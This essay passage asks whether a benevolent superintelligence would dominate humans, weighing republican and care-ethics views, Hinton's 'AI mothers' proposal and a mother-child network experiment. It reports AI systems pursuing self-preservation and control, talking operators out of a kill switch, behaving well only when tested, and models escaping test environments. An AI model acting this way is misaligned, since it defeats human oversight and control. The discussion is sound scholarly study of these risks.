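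The hardest reply for Sparrow to answer is that engineers might build the machine so that it never wants to harm us. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he draws a narrow distinction between a machine that never wants to harm us and one that *could not* want to. The first could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would still be subject to its will, and only the second would leave us free. Sparrow doubts that anything with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also fears that fixing its motives would make permanent any mistake it made about our interests.

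Pettit leaves a similar opening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a power-holder's inner restraint reduces domination only if it disables him, as a deep-seated neurosis might. But a machine that could not want to hurt its ward would not necessarily leave her free, because it might still overrule her for her own good. To prevent that, the engineers would have to make it unable to override her considered decisions. She could then overrule the machine, so she would no longer be a satisfied ward.

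Sparrow's use of the eyeball test is less convincing. He says that we could not meet a superintelligence as equals because we would not be its equals, and that we would pander to it as cats and dogs do to their owners. But being less clever is no reason to lower one's eyes. A citizen can look a Nobel laureate in the eye if the laureate has no hold over her. And if the ward knows that her carer is benevolent and will stay so, it is hard to say what she has reason to fear. The test works well for husbands and employers, whose goodwill can lapse, but its result is less clear than the definition's when a master's goodwill is certain.

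### Does unused power wrong anyone?

Kittay rejects the definition. In *Love's Labor* she holds that unequal power becomes domination only when someone uses it against the other person's interests and without moral legitimacy. She had good reason to want a narrower account, because care always involves unequal power. If having power over somebody were enough for domination, Peggy would have dominated Sesha while she was watching the leaf fall.

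Other feminists have made the same objection. Marilyn Friedman, whose theory of autonomy the ward could satisfy, points out that a carer who would never want to hurt anyone is still able to infect a wound instead of cleaning it, or push a man down the stairs instead of helping him up. She finds it absurd to call this ability domination, so she restricts the term to actual or attempted interference. Pettit accepts the consequence, and says that without laws to restrain them, loving parents dominate their children just as cruel ones do.

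Costa defends Pettit on this point in *Is Neo‐Republicanism Bad for Women?* (2013). If domination required interference, a wife who kept her husband from interfering by charming him, flattering him or staying out of his way would not be dominated, even though she would spend most of her life managing him. The theory also treats carers less harshly than it first appears to, because it takes legal constraints into account. A nurse could infect a patient's wound, but she would probably go to prison for it, which reduces her power to dominate the patient.

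| Case | Pettit's definition | Kittay's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with severe cognitive disabilities | Her carers dominate her to the extent that nobody checks them | No domination while they use their power for her good |
| Man who directs an assistant | Little domination, while he can dismiss her | None, unless she abuses her position |
| Adult under kindly guardianship | The guardian dominates her, though less because a court can remove him | None while he serves her interests |
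| Satisfied ward | The superintelligence dominates her completely | None while it serves her interests |

The two definitions differ little in practice over the woman with severe cognitive disabilities. Kittay would want someone to monitor the carers, if only to catch the bad ones, and Pettit would be content with good carers who are monitored. The definitions differ sharply over the guardian and the superintelligence. If a guardian denies a woman control that she is able to exercise, Kittay can still criticise this as a breach of one of her own conditions for good care, but she cannot call it domination.

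The dispute is about whether power wrongs the person under it even when nobody uses it. The example of Costa's wife does not settle this, because the power makes her life worse every day. Neither does the example in *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* of slaves whose masters do not interfere with them. These slaves try to anticipate the master's wishes, ingratiate themselves and give up ambitions that might displease him, and Kittay could count all of that as harm.

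A cleaner case would have no such drawbacks. Suppose a tenant learns, years after moving out, that her landlord could have evicted her overnight. He knew this but would never have done it, and she never worried about it. Pettit says people in her position were unfree without knowing it. She may well be alarmed when she finds out, but perhaps only by the risk she ran, since the landlord might have died and left the house to a crueler brother. If we stipulate that this could not have happened, her complaint becomes much weaker. She can still object that she had her home only by his permission. That seems a real defect in her position, and a reason to change the law if it could be done easily, but it would be odd to consider it as bad as an actual eviction.

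It would also be odd to say that the landlord wronged her, but Pettit's theory does not require this, because he holds that there can be a complaint about domination without an offender. The complaint may be against a bystander, usually the state, that could have put things right and did not. We can therefore agree with Kittay that Peggy did nothing wrong by having power over Sesha, and still say that Sesha would have had a complaint against any state that left her carers unsupervised. The institution where staff hosed men down in groups is an example of what such a complaint is about.

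The ward has no state above the superintelligence to complain to. She could complain about the people who built it, who may be long dead, or to the superintelligence itself. Its defence is weaker because it is the only party that could put things right. A landlord may be unable to change a bad law, but a superintelligence that could give people a veto and declines to is choosing to keep its power, even if it leaves that power unused. That choice needs a justification even on Kittay's view of care, which asks a carer to leave people as much control as they can exercise.

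### God and the benevolent alien

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, looks for one. Luck begins by explaining why the best case matters. People board planes despite a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. If Sparrow is right that even benevolent power dominates, the best case with AI resembles that hijacking. Others think it would be pleasant, and Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying, "We want to be the family pet".

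Luck's version of Sparrow's argument, slightly shortened, is this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him: omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. This God is also perfectly good, because he always knows the best thing to do and nothing irrational stops him from doing it. The argument would also work with a lesser God who had at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the superintelligence. God need only be able to intervene in the world, even if he never has.

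Each of Sparrow's answers also applies to God. God would mean well, but so does a benevolent dictator. He might consult us, but we could not depose him or look him in the eye as equals. Sparrow's doubt about hard-wired limits looks weaker here, because a perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, yet few people conclude that he is not an agent. So anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must reject one of the premises. Luck says the same of an alien civilisation that could interfere with us but was wise and kind enough to do so only when interfering was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed.

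Luck also cites a 1997 passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he describes. Luck concedes that Pettit may just be saying that humans are corruptible, which is surely the right reading.

The parallel is good, but a republican can respond in several ways. The simplest is to accept the conclusion and hope there is no God. Another is to point out that Luck's God cannot want to wrong anyone, whereas the ward's superintelligence merely does not want to, a difference that was central to Sparrow's third answer. This only partly succeeds, because such a God could still overrule people for their own good. A believer might add that God's authority is unique. The radical Protestants who thought it close to idolatry to submit to a human master did not object to submitting to God, but they would hardly have accepted submitting to a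 machine.

Hoping that God exists is also different from deciding to create a superintelligence, because God's existence is not a human choice. Sparrow is writing about research that people could stop, and the people doing it might get it wrong.

### The two futures

Luck's own solution is to qualify the first premise. He imagines two futures. In the first, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. People use it to invent technologies that transform them, and despite its efforts they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they attack every alien civilisation that has or is close to having its own superintelligence, and eventually destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can act against human interests. Events unfold the same way until the attack, which the superintelligence stops.

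The second future is plainly better, though the superintelligence in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want a good deal of freedom, but not so much that nothing could dominate us even with good reason. He calls this being optimally free. The ideal dominator would leave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to step in when that was right, and it would treat the loss of freedom as a harm. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but leave alone a parent who scolded a little too harshly.

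Luck is right that freedom from domination is not the only thing worth wanting. Sparrow nearly concedes this when he says there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pet, though he thinks we should see the prospect as a threat. But the example concerns harm to others. Almost everyone thinks it right to stop one group from exterminating another, and destroying aliens is not among Pettit's basic liberties, which everyone must be able to exercise together. The satisfied ward is not about to attack anyone, and a power to prevent atrocities would not by itself entitle the superintelligence to decide how she lives.

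Luck could answer that anything strong enough to stop a galactic war is also strong enough to run her life. He may be right, and then we would have to weigh the atrocities prevented against the freedom lost. His two futures make this look easy because they include only a machine that must obey and a machine that nobody can check. They leave out a machine with the standing of a constitutional court, which could block a war but would have to justify its decision afterwards to people who could overrule it on other matters. Such a machine may be impossible to build, but that is an engineering claim and needs its own evidence.

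The phrase "optimal freedom" is also misleading. A superintelligence that interfered as rarely as possible would give people a great deal of latitude, but on Pettit's theory they would still have hardly any liberty, because it could interfere with anything at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that republicans of his school deny that self-restraint by the powerful can even reduce domination. Luck has described how best to treat people who are not free, and why it might be worth being unfree in that way. Someone who never accepted Pettit's theory could call this condition freedom, but Luck began by accepting it.

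He claims only that the loss of freedom need not make a friendly superintelligence bad if the right kind of agent held the power, not that it would be good. He is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

### Parents and their discretion

Luck finds support for optimal freedom in ordinary family life. Anca Gheaus (2020), a political philosopher with republican sympathies, argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents dominate their children and that good child-rearing cannot entirely avoid it. But she also thinks parents have far more power than their children need them to have.

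Young children have neither the ability nor the authority to control how adults treat them, so she uses an older sense of "arbitrary". In this sense, power over a child is arbitrary if its holder can use it with impunity in ways that do not track the child's interests. Those interests include becoming autonomous and making decisions as soon as the child is ready for them.

Gheaus gives two main reasons why nobody could remove all such power. Parents have to make many quick decisions while living their own lives, and even the best will sometimes choose what suits them. Children also need intimacy, and a family would have little of it if an inspector reviewed every bedtime or the parents constantly censored themselves. So a child has an interest in being raised by people who could get away with putting her interests second, though not in their actually doing so. Gheaus thinks this is regrettable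 and would avoid it if nothing were lost by doing so.

Gheaus proposes breaking up the parents' monopoly. Every child would go to day care from an early age and have something like secular godparents, adults outside the household who had a lasting bond with her. Parents could not shut these people out except for the child's own sake. If things went wrong at home, the child could turn to someone who knew her. Gheaus draws on Pettit's remark that a person gains dominating power by being the only doctor or police officer around.

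This is a careful defence of a limited amount of domination, but very little of it applies to the satisfied ward. Parents need discretion because they are busy and tired and have their own interests. A superintelligence that needed nothing from people could consider every decision at leisure, so it would not have these excuses. Intimacy might still require some privacy from inspectors, if people can be intimate with a superintelligence. But Gheaus says children need affectionate human beings "rather than robots" to decide things for them. The ward's carer is also the only doctor and police officer in the world, and the ward has no godparent to turn to.

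Above all, children grow up. A parent's power over a baby or a girl of three is legitimate partly because it shrinks as the child becomes able to decide for herself. A parent who still had the same power over her at thirty would be a tyrant. The ward, by contrast, is already an adult, and the arrangement never ends.

Luck acknowledges the problem, saying that children's mental capabilities make them vulnerable in ways that may justify benevolent domination, "whereas this is not the case for adults." In a footnote he mentions that someone could argue that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, but he declines to make that argument. He takes from Gheaus only the claim that domination is sometimes permissible. That claim is true, but it does not help much in a case where none of her reasons for permitting domination apply.

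Gheaus, in *Having slaves and raising children*, observes that a benevolent slave-owner who reads Pettit can free his slaves, while a parent who gave up custody to the state would hardly be serving the child. The superintelligence would be like the slave-owner if people could still run their own affairs, perhaps with its advice. It would be justified in keeping its power only if they no longer could, which would make it more like the parent. But if they had lost that ability in its care, its justification would rely on an incapacity it had helped to produce.

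### Unfree, but degraded?

The ward can be unfree in Pettit's sense without noticing it, feeling humiliated or losing any of her abilities. People who depend on a master's goodwill often lower their ambitions and stop speaking plainly, but those are effects of domination, and a ward who trusted her carer completely might be dominated without suffering them.

Standing is the difficult issue. Kolodny thinks that what we really object to in slavery and caste is inferiority to another person, which he calls subordination. Pettit disagrees, and distinguishes subordination from domination. On his reading, subordination requires that the stronger party use or welcome its power, or that the weaker party submit to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that Kolodny's account would be satisfied if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted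 this power, whereas his own account requires a change in the law.

Kolodny also holds that only a natural person can subordinate anyone. A state can have terrible power over me, but he thinks that saying I rank below it is a kind of category mistake, and he says much the same about artificial persons. If he is right, the ward is under an alien power but is nobody's inferior, so it is wrong to call her degraded.

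His reason is stronger for states than for a superintelligence. He says that a state, without its robes and badges, is just other people, to whom one might be inferior. The ward's superintelligence has no people behind it, unless a company or a government controls it, in which case everyone else would be subordinate to them in the ordinary way. But the ward would talk to it, take its advice and see it easily do what she does badly. People rank themselves against anything they can hold a conversation with, so they would probably rank themselves against a superintelligence too.

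Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, links unfreedom more closely to degradation. She thinks domination consists in a social order that gives some people a lower status than others, and that defining it as the mere capacity to interfere is far too broad. Suppose a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave-owner at knifepoint. The robber has power for a few minutes, but it would be perverse to call him the dominator, because law and custom still treat him as property.

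On this view, how the ward would fare depends on what status people had in the new order. Pettit says that part of being free is counting as "a voice worth hearing". A superintelligence might treat every human being with great respect, but it would be granting that status as a courtesy, and people could not hold it to account if it stopped. This loss of standing is the most plausible sense in which the ward's position degrades her, though it is much less degrading than being hosed down in a dormitory.

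Kolodny lists gratitude to the powerful for not using their power as one of the signs of submission. A patient can thank a nurse for changing her dressing without degrading herself, but if she starts thanking the nurse for not hurting her, someone should tell the hospital's managers. A person in a superintelligence's care would have a great deal to be grateful for, and it would matter whether she was thanking it for its help or for not harming her.

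## Caregiving as a model for superintelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could stop a superintelligence from having this sort of power over them. He hopes instead to make it care about them as a mother cares about her baby. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

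A system that acts in the world has to set smaller goals on the way to larger ones, just as someone travelling to America first has to get to an airport. Staying in existence and gaining more control will help it achieve whatever larger goals it has, so Hinton expects clever systems to pursue both without being asked. Technology companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes Hinton as saying, "That's not going to work." He thinks a superintelligence could control us as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets.

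*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) contains Hinton's fullest account of the idea. He said a kill switch would fail because the machine could talk the person in charge out of using it. He therefore looked for cases in which something less intelligent controls something much more intelligent, and found only one, a baby and its mother. Evolution made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying, rewarded her for being nice to it, and made her genuinely care about it. Engineers would have to achieve something similar, so that the machine cared more about people than about itself.

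Hinton thinks this would also solve the problem that a superintelligence could rewrite the code that made it care. He says most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts, even to sleep better, because they know the baby would suffer. A machine that cared about people would keep caring for the same reason. If one AI mother went wrong, the others might restrain it, and he doubts that anything else could.

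The argument about the code is good, but it covers only the changes an agent makes on purpose. An agent uses its current values to decide whether to change them, so one that cares deeply about people has a reason to go on caring. Its care might still drift as it learns new things, and the argument does not show how to produce that care in the first place.

Hinton said in August 2025 that he did not know how to do that. In December he said he had held the view for only a few months and had not read everything others had written about it. BetaKit reported that in 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that the proposal was "the best I can do here, so far". He returned to Ai4 that August, a month after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan quotes him as saying that we might still make machines care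 about us "because we're still in control".

By October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he was asking whether there was still time. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he also warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. A system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, which would make imitated care hard to tell from real care.

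A baby has only limited control over its mother. Its crying gets her out of bed, but she decides whether it needs milk or medicine, and it can neither leave nor overrule her. The satisfied ward is in the same position, so if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, humans would live as the ward does. Gheaus defended parents' power over children partly because children grow up, but humans under Hinton's plan might always remain dependent.

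### A test with thirsty people

Hinton answered "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun. Balogh (2026), of Semmelweis University in Hungary, quotes this reply in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and then attempts that work. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In Balogh's approach, one neural network, the "mother", therefore trains another, the "child", to care about third parties.

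The child network acts in a small simulated world where people get thirsty. It can bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task, and a request for water expires after two steps. During training, the mother network blocks harmful actions and substitutes better ones, while the child learns to score every action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the thirsty person, including the chances to help that the action leaves for later. After the mother network is gone, the child may choose only among actions that score at least one half or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It uses its own reward only to choose between these permitted actions.

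Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing it over would poison someone, and if the network carried on with its own task, it would have too little time left to help safely. The veto blocks both options, so the network can only replace the water. Balogh uses a veto because, if a rule merely scaled down the value of harmful actions, a large enough reward could still make one the best choice. In a test that combined this world with one in which the child had to avoid harmful words, networks with the protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

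Balogh also proves that if neither a network's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, it learns the same behaviour whatever harm it does. This supports Hinton's view that somebody has to put the care in. But the experiment does not test his claim that a caring machine would choose to stay caring, just as a mother who could switch off her care would not want to. The guarantees hold while the veto and the rule for updating the network are protected from change, and Balogh says there is no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them.

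The scoring also leaves out whether the thirsty people ever learn to fetch their own water. Bringing clean water scores 1, as does any other outcome without harm, while missing a request scores 0.2 and poisoning someone scores 0.

### Dignity, agency and instinct

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, co-founder of World Labs and old friend of Hinton's, replied to him at Ai4 the day after his 2025 speech. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said, according to Egan. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to let go of their dignity.

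If Kittay is right, people can accept care without losing dignity, since babies and people who need lifelong care have as much dignity as anyone. Li's appeal to agency is stronger, because a baby has very little agency and the comparison with a mother does not explain how adults would keep theirs. But Li was talking about a powerful tool, while Hinton fears machines that are no longer tools. Saying that agency matters does not show someone who expects a superintelligence to seek control how to prevent it.

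Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the AI company Softmax, suggested building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values. That would leave more room for agency, though Hinton could fairly ask what people would contribute once AI was better at everything.

Other critics attacked the idea of maternal instinct. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women do not bond with their babies immediately, and research finds the bond is often learned over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who says that men constructed the image of instantly selfless mothers over decades and called it science. TechCentral.ie relays the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The article adds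 that machines can at best simulate caring, which does not guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change.

Most of this does not undermine Hinton's argument, which requires only some reliable way for a stronger party to come to care about a weaker one. Not every mother has to love her baby at first sight, and a devoted adoptive father would also serve as an example. The biology shows how evolution produced care, but it does not rule out other ways of producing it. Still, if people learn to care for a child by looking after it, engineers may be unable to install care in advance. They would then have to raise the machine and see how it turned out. Hinton also mentioned that mothers feel social pressure to look after their babies. If part of a mother's reliability comes from relatives, neighbours and the law, his example is less encouraging, because a superintelligence would face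 no such pressure except from other superintelligences.

### What care is supposed to achieve

In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick treated mothering as work that men can also do. She gave it three aims: to preserve the child's life, to foster its growth, and to raise it so that other people will accept it. These aims can conflict, as when a father keeps his daughter safe by never letting her climb a tree but gives her less room to grow.

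Hinton mostly talks about human survival, understandably, since he is worried about extinction. But he went further on one of his slides in Toronto, saying that AI with a maternal instinct would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik puts humans, rather than AI, in the role of carer. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she asks how to give a robot the same goals as ours and recommends learning from the parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers who raise children. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises her view that a good carer supports the other person's own developing agency rather than trying to produce a predetermined result.

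This limits how much a carer can usefully do herself. A mother may as well tie her son's shoes if all that matters is that they are tied, but if he is supposed to learn to tie them himself, she has to wait while he tries.

Brian Christian, who writes about computer science and human life, goes further in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025). He says that true care must empower people to look after one another and "to no longer need care", and he uses two stories as warnings. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms where a machine meets their needs, and most have lost interest in seeing one another. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt", a house does everything for a family, and when the father proposes to turn it off for a while, his son is appalled that he might have to tie his own shoes. Comfort makes the people in both stories so helpless, although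 both also contain plain cruelty: Forster's society kills babies who seem likely to grow too strong, and Bradbury's children finally set the lions in their virtual nursery on their parents. The stories are not evidence of what would happen.

Sesha will need care all her life, and it would be absurd to say that her carers have failed. This is a problem for the view that care succeeds by making itself unnecessary. On that view, a superintelligence that looked after people for ever would have failed, as parents would if their healthy forty-year-old son could not cook for himself. Christian partly recognises the problem. He says that hospice care cannot lead to independence, but that a carer can still prepare someone, as far as possible, for an experience of their own, even if that is death.

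Hinton remarked in passing that mothers of a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are still want the child to do the best it can. This suggests a better answer, that care should aim at what a particular person can become able to do. For most children that includes living without their parents, but for some people it does not. Lifelong care is a failure only if the person still needs help with things she could have learned and would have wanted to learn. A superintelligence that cured cancers for a thousand years might not have failed anybody, but it probably would have if it also settled every quarrel between neighbours, so that nobody knew how to apologise.

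A carer with this aim still has to estimate what people can do, and the phrase "rather limited potential" is a little worrying. Human potential is limited compared with a superintelligence's, but that comparison doesn't show how much people could learn. Low estimates also tend to be self-fulfilling. If a mother keeps her son away from the stove because she doesn't trust him near it, he won't learn to cook, and his inability will seem to prove her right. A good carer therefore has to let people try some things that she expects them to do badly.

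### Is AI training turning into caregiving?

Christian argues that the way engineers train AI is moving towards a relationship of care. In reinforcement learning, a person sets a numerical reward and the system learns by trial and error to maximize it. At this stage the person is like a manager who sets incentives for a subordinate. Two graduate students in the 1990s gave a football-playing system a small reward for taking possession of the ball, so it learned to vibrate its paddle against the ball and take possession many times a second. Children do this too. When a psychologist praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she tipped them back onto the floor to earn more praise.

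From around 2000, researchers also worked on the reverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. The system watches what someone does, infers what she is trying to achieve, and takes on that aim. A Stanford team used it to have a model helicopter learn stunts from expert pilots. Christian compares this to an apprentice watching a teacher, and to eighteen-month-olds, who will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. The method also resembles care because the stronger party serves the weaker one's aims, which reverses the usual relation of power.

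The third method requires no demonstration. In 2017 researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took a few hundred comparisons and about an hour. Companies later used the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. Christian describes the result as the response a focus group would most approve of.

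He is right that these systems have become better at finding out what people want. But none of the three methods checks whether a person can do more afterwards than before. A student who prefers a finished essay to a useful hint will teach the system to write essays. Christian recognises the problem and says a system that simply adopts a compulsive gambler's apparent aims will help him gamble.

Parents sometimes refuse what a child wants, and Christian lists several possible justifications for a machine that did the same. The carer may have wishes of its own, the child's future self may be grateful, the refusal may serve the child's higher purposes, or some things may simply be good or bad for people. These are reasonable grounds for stopping a toddler from sticking a fork in an electrical socket. But they would justify almost anything if a carer applied them to adults who could not overrule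 it, so a machine trying to promote growth would need to rely mostly on teaching and very little on refusal.

### Russell's passengers and Rousse's four skills

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the loss of human abilities "enfeeblement". As AI takes over more work, people gradually lose the knowledge and know-how to maintain their own civilisation, and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase Rousse quotes. Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural as well as technical, and proposes an ethos of "autonomy, agency, and ability".

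Scot Rousse, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Topos Institute, agrees about the remedy's cultural side but thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Forgetting how the engines work is bad, but Rousse is more afraid that the passengers will stop minding about much at all. By "care" he means being involved in the world in such a way that some things matter more than others. This need not be kind or even decent, and he says that drug cartels care about their operations in this sense. He divides it into four skills that people lose if they do not practise them:

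- Receptivity is being struck by something before working out what use it is, as when people fall in love. A dating app that arranges the options in advance leaves less room for it.
- Linguistic articulation is turning a vague feeling that something is wrong into words that others can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against treatment that they had found hard to describe.
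- Commitment under uncertainty is staking oneself on a person or a project without a guarantee. Someone who always follows a machine's recommendation gets little practice at this.
- Conscientious coordination is making requests and promises, holding one another to them, and repairing things when they go wrong. AI agents that arrange everyone's affairs could take over much of this work.

Rousse wants designers to move "from catering to caring" by building systems that give people chances to use these skills. For example, a system could help a man work out what he wants to say to his brother instead of writing the letter for him.

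Rousse's position paper gives no measurements showing that people who use AI are losing any of the four skills. The danger is easiest to believe for promises and repairs, which clearly take practice, but it is less obvious that falling in love does. Help with words can also increase a person's power to speak, as when someone whose speech is hard to understand writes a complaint with an assistant's help. Rousse allows for this when he says that systems should support people's own articulation rather than replace it.

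His revision of Russell matters for the case of the satisfied ward. A benevolent superintelligence could preserve everything humanity ever knew and teach it to anyone who asked, which would address much of Russell's worry. But this would not help people who no longer cared enough to ask. Russell's worry also remains, because people can care passionately about humanity's future and still be unable to direct it.

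The case of the man who directs an assistant shows that the amount of help does not cause the damage. He does almost none of the physical work of getting dressed, but he has to decide what he wants, say it, risk trusting a new assistant, and resolve things with her when she is late. In doing so, he practises at least three of Rousse's skills. The ward might need far less physical help and still practise none of them.

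### Tang: help people care for one another

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would use AI to strengthen the care people give each other instead of having AI supply it. In a speech archived on SayIt, Tang says that artists and journalists, among others, know that the meaning of their work lies in the relationships they build through it and not just in what they produce, though "a machine in the sky" that solves everything may appeal to people who lack community spirit. Tang considers it a category error to confuse the output with the care, and warns against giving up human relationships for "synthetic intimacy" or to maximise a number such as GDP.

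In a village with several lonely old people, a superintelligence could keep each of them company all day, and might do it very well. On Tang's approach, it would instead find out which neighbours were free to visit, arrange lifts, translate where necessary, and remind people of birthdays. The old people would still have company, and their neighbours would still be needed. Christian makes a related point about the machines in Forster and Bradbury. Children want to help others almost from birth, and he thinks the chance to do so is one of the few things those machines could not provide.

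The proposal does not answer Hinton, since it assumes that people still decide what AI is for. It could also preserve the unfairness Kittay complains of, if "care between humans" meant that the same women kept doing the work. Some people would also reasonably prefer a machine to a neighbour for help in the bath. Tang's approach is most convincing for care such as companionship, where the relationship is much of the point.

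### Care that would leave people able

Lasting care is least likely to weaken people's abilities if the carer does for them what they cannot do, teaches them what they can learn, and leaves them a good deal to do for one another. The carer also has to step back now and then, because otherwise nobody can tell whether people still have the abilities they no longer need to use. For example, a superintelligence might run a city's water supply for eleven months of the year and let human engineers run it for the twelfth, which would show whether they had kept their skill.

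Nobody has tested such an arrangement with a superintelligence. Gopnik, Christian, Rousse and Tang offer reasons and examples but report no trial of whether AI designed on their principles keeps people capable. Hinton's aim is more basic, but IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for ensuring that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first.

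Stepping back also has a drawback, because the engineers would sometimes make mistakes that the machine would not. Balogh's veto would forbid this. A missed request scores 0.2, so the child network could not let a thirsty person wait while she learned to find the tap if it had a safer choice. A carer built to prevent every avoidable harm would also have to count the loss of an ability as a harm and weigh it against thirst.

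If a superintelligence did all this well, people still couldn't overrule it, but they would be able to run much of their own lives. The best excuse for not letting them do so, that they were incapable of it, would no longer apply.

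## How dependence on superintelligence differs from human dependence

Hinton compares a caring superintelligence to a mother with her baby. If he had compared it to a hired assistant, or to the office that runs a refugee camp, he might have thought differently about how much power it should have.

### The case a theorist starts from

Philosophers of care disagree for much the same reason, according to van der Weele (2021), in *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations*. They share the word "dependency", but each has a particular sort of person in mind and generalises from that person. There are four of these starting cases, and each brings out some things and hides others:

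- The infant makes dependence look universal and care look obviously good, since everyone was once a baby. But most babies grow up, so a theorist who starts here may overlook dependence that lasts, and may treat the carer's greater power as natural.
- The physically disabled person could run her own life if helpers did not take it over. Dependence then looks like something society imposes, often through care itself. People who cannot run their own lives drop out of view, and so do the hardships of carers.
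- The person with a profound intellectual disability, who is Kittay's case, will need help with everything for life. This draws attention to the people who give the help. It tends to hide what she does on her own account, and the danger that her carer becomes her only link to the rest of society.
- The refugee, who comes from the work of the philosopher Judith Butler, depends on governments and strangers she will never meet. Her case shows that dependence can be political and that care can do violence, but it offers little help in telling good care from bad.

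Jenny Morris, who writes about disability, moved from one of these cases to another. In 1997 she argued that nobody could have both care and empowerment. Four years later she had come to value some kinds of care, and explained why by describing a young man she had met during her research. He had been at a residential school since he was four. His parents and the staff said that he had no way of indicating yes or no, and she saw him interact with nobody. After he went home to live with his parents, she watched him take an active part in relationships with staff and other disabled people at his new day centre. Van der Weele adds that attitudes to care can also influence the choice of case, since a writer who already distrusts care may choose one that supports the distrust.

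The satisfied ward's dependence is permanent, like Sesha's, but she can make decisions, like the man who directs an assistant, and she has no more control over the system she depends on than a refugee has. If we compare her only with the infant, we will mostly notice how well the superintelligence looks after her, whereas her position seems outrageous if we compare her only with the man. Van der Weele recommends setting the cases beside one another instead of choosing between them. For the ward, this means asking of each feature of her dependence whether people already live with it and whether it degrades them.

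### A carer that stays for ever and needs nothing

The ward's dependence will never end, but neither will Sesha's, and if Kittay is right, this does not degrade Sesha. Permanence even has an advantage for the ward. Parents of a disabled child worry about who will look after her when they are dead, and the ward's carer will not die. But a person with a lifelong need usually has a succession of human carers, and a newcomer sometimes sees what the others missed. Morris's young man had spent years among people, perhaps kind ones, who agreed that he could not communicate. The ward has only one carer, so no newcomer will ever notice what it has missed.

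A son may one day feed the mother who fed him, but Sesha will never look after her mother, Eva Kittay. Kittay says that Sesha gives something back through her joy and love. Some critics find this account too passive because it counts only what a carer may choose to accept and leaves out a dependent person's power to object or do something unexpected. Either way, one-sided care doesn't degrade Sesha. But her carers were once dependent babies themselves, which gives them a reason to treat her as an equal that a superintelligence would lack towards the people in its care.

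The superintelligence also needs nothing from the ward, whereas almost every human carer needs something. An assistant needs wages, and a mother usually wants her child to love her. The closest human case may be a rich man who pays a stranger's pension and never thinks about it. The money does not degrade the stranger, and the rich man has no motive to exploit him. A carer with no needs would also avoid the derivative dependence that wears out human carers. But the stranger has nothing to bargain with, so if the payments stop and no contract protects him, he can only ask for them to resume.

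Animals that depend on humans can fare badly once humans no longer need them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) recalls that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. This history makes Samuel Butler's comparison of people with well-kept horses less reassuring.

### Nobody outside to ask

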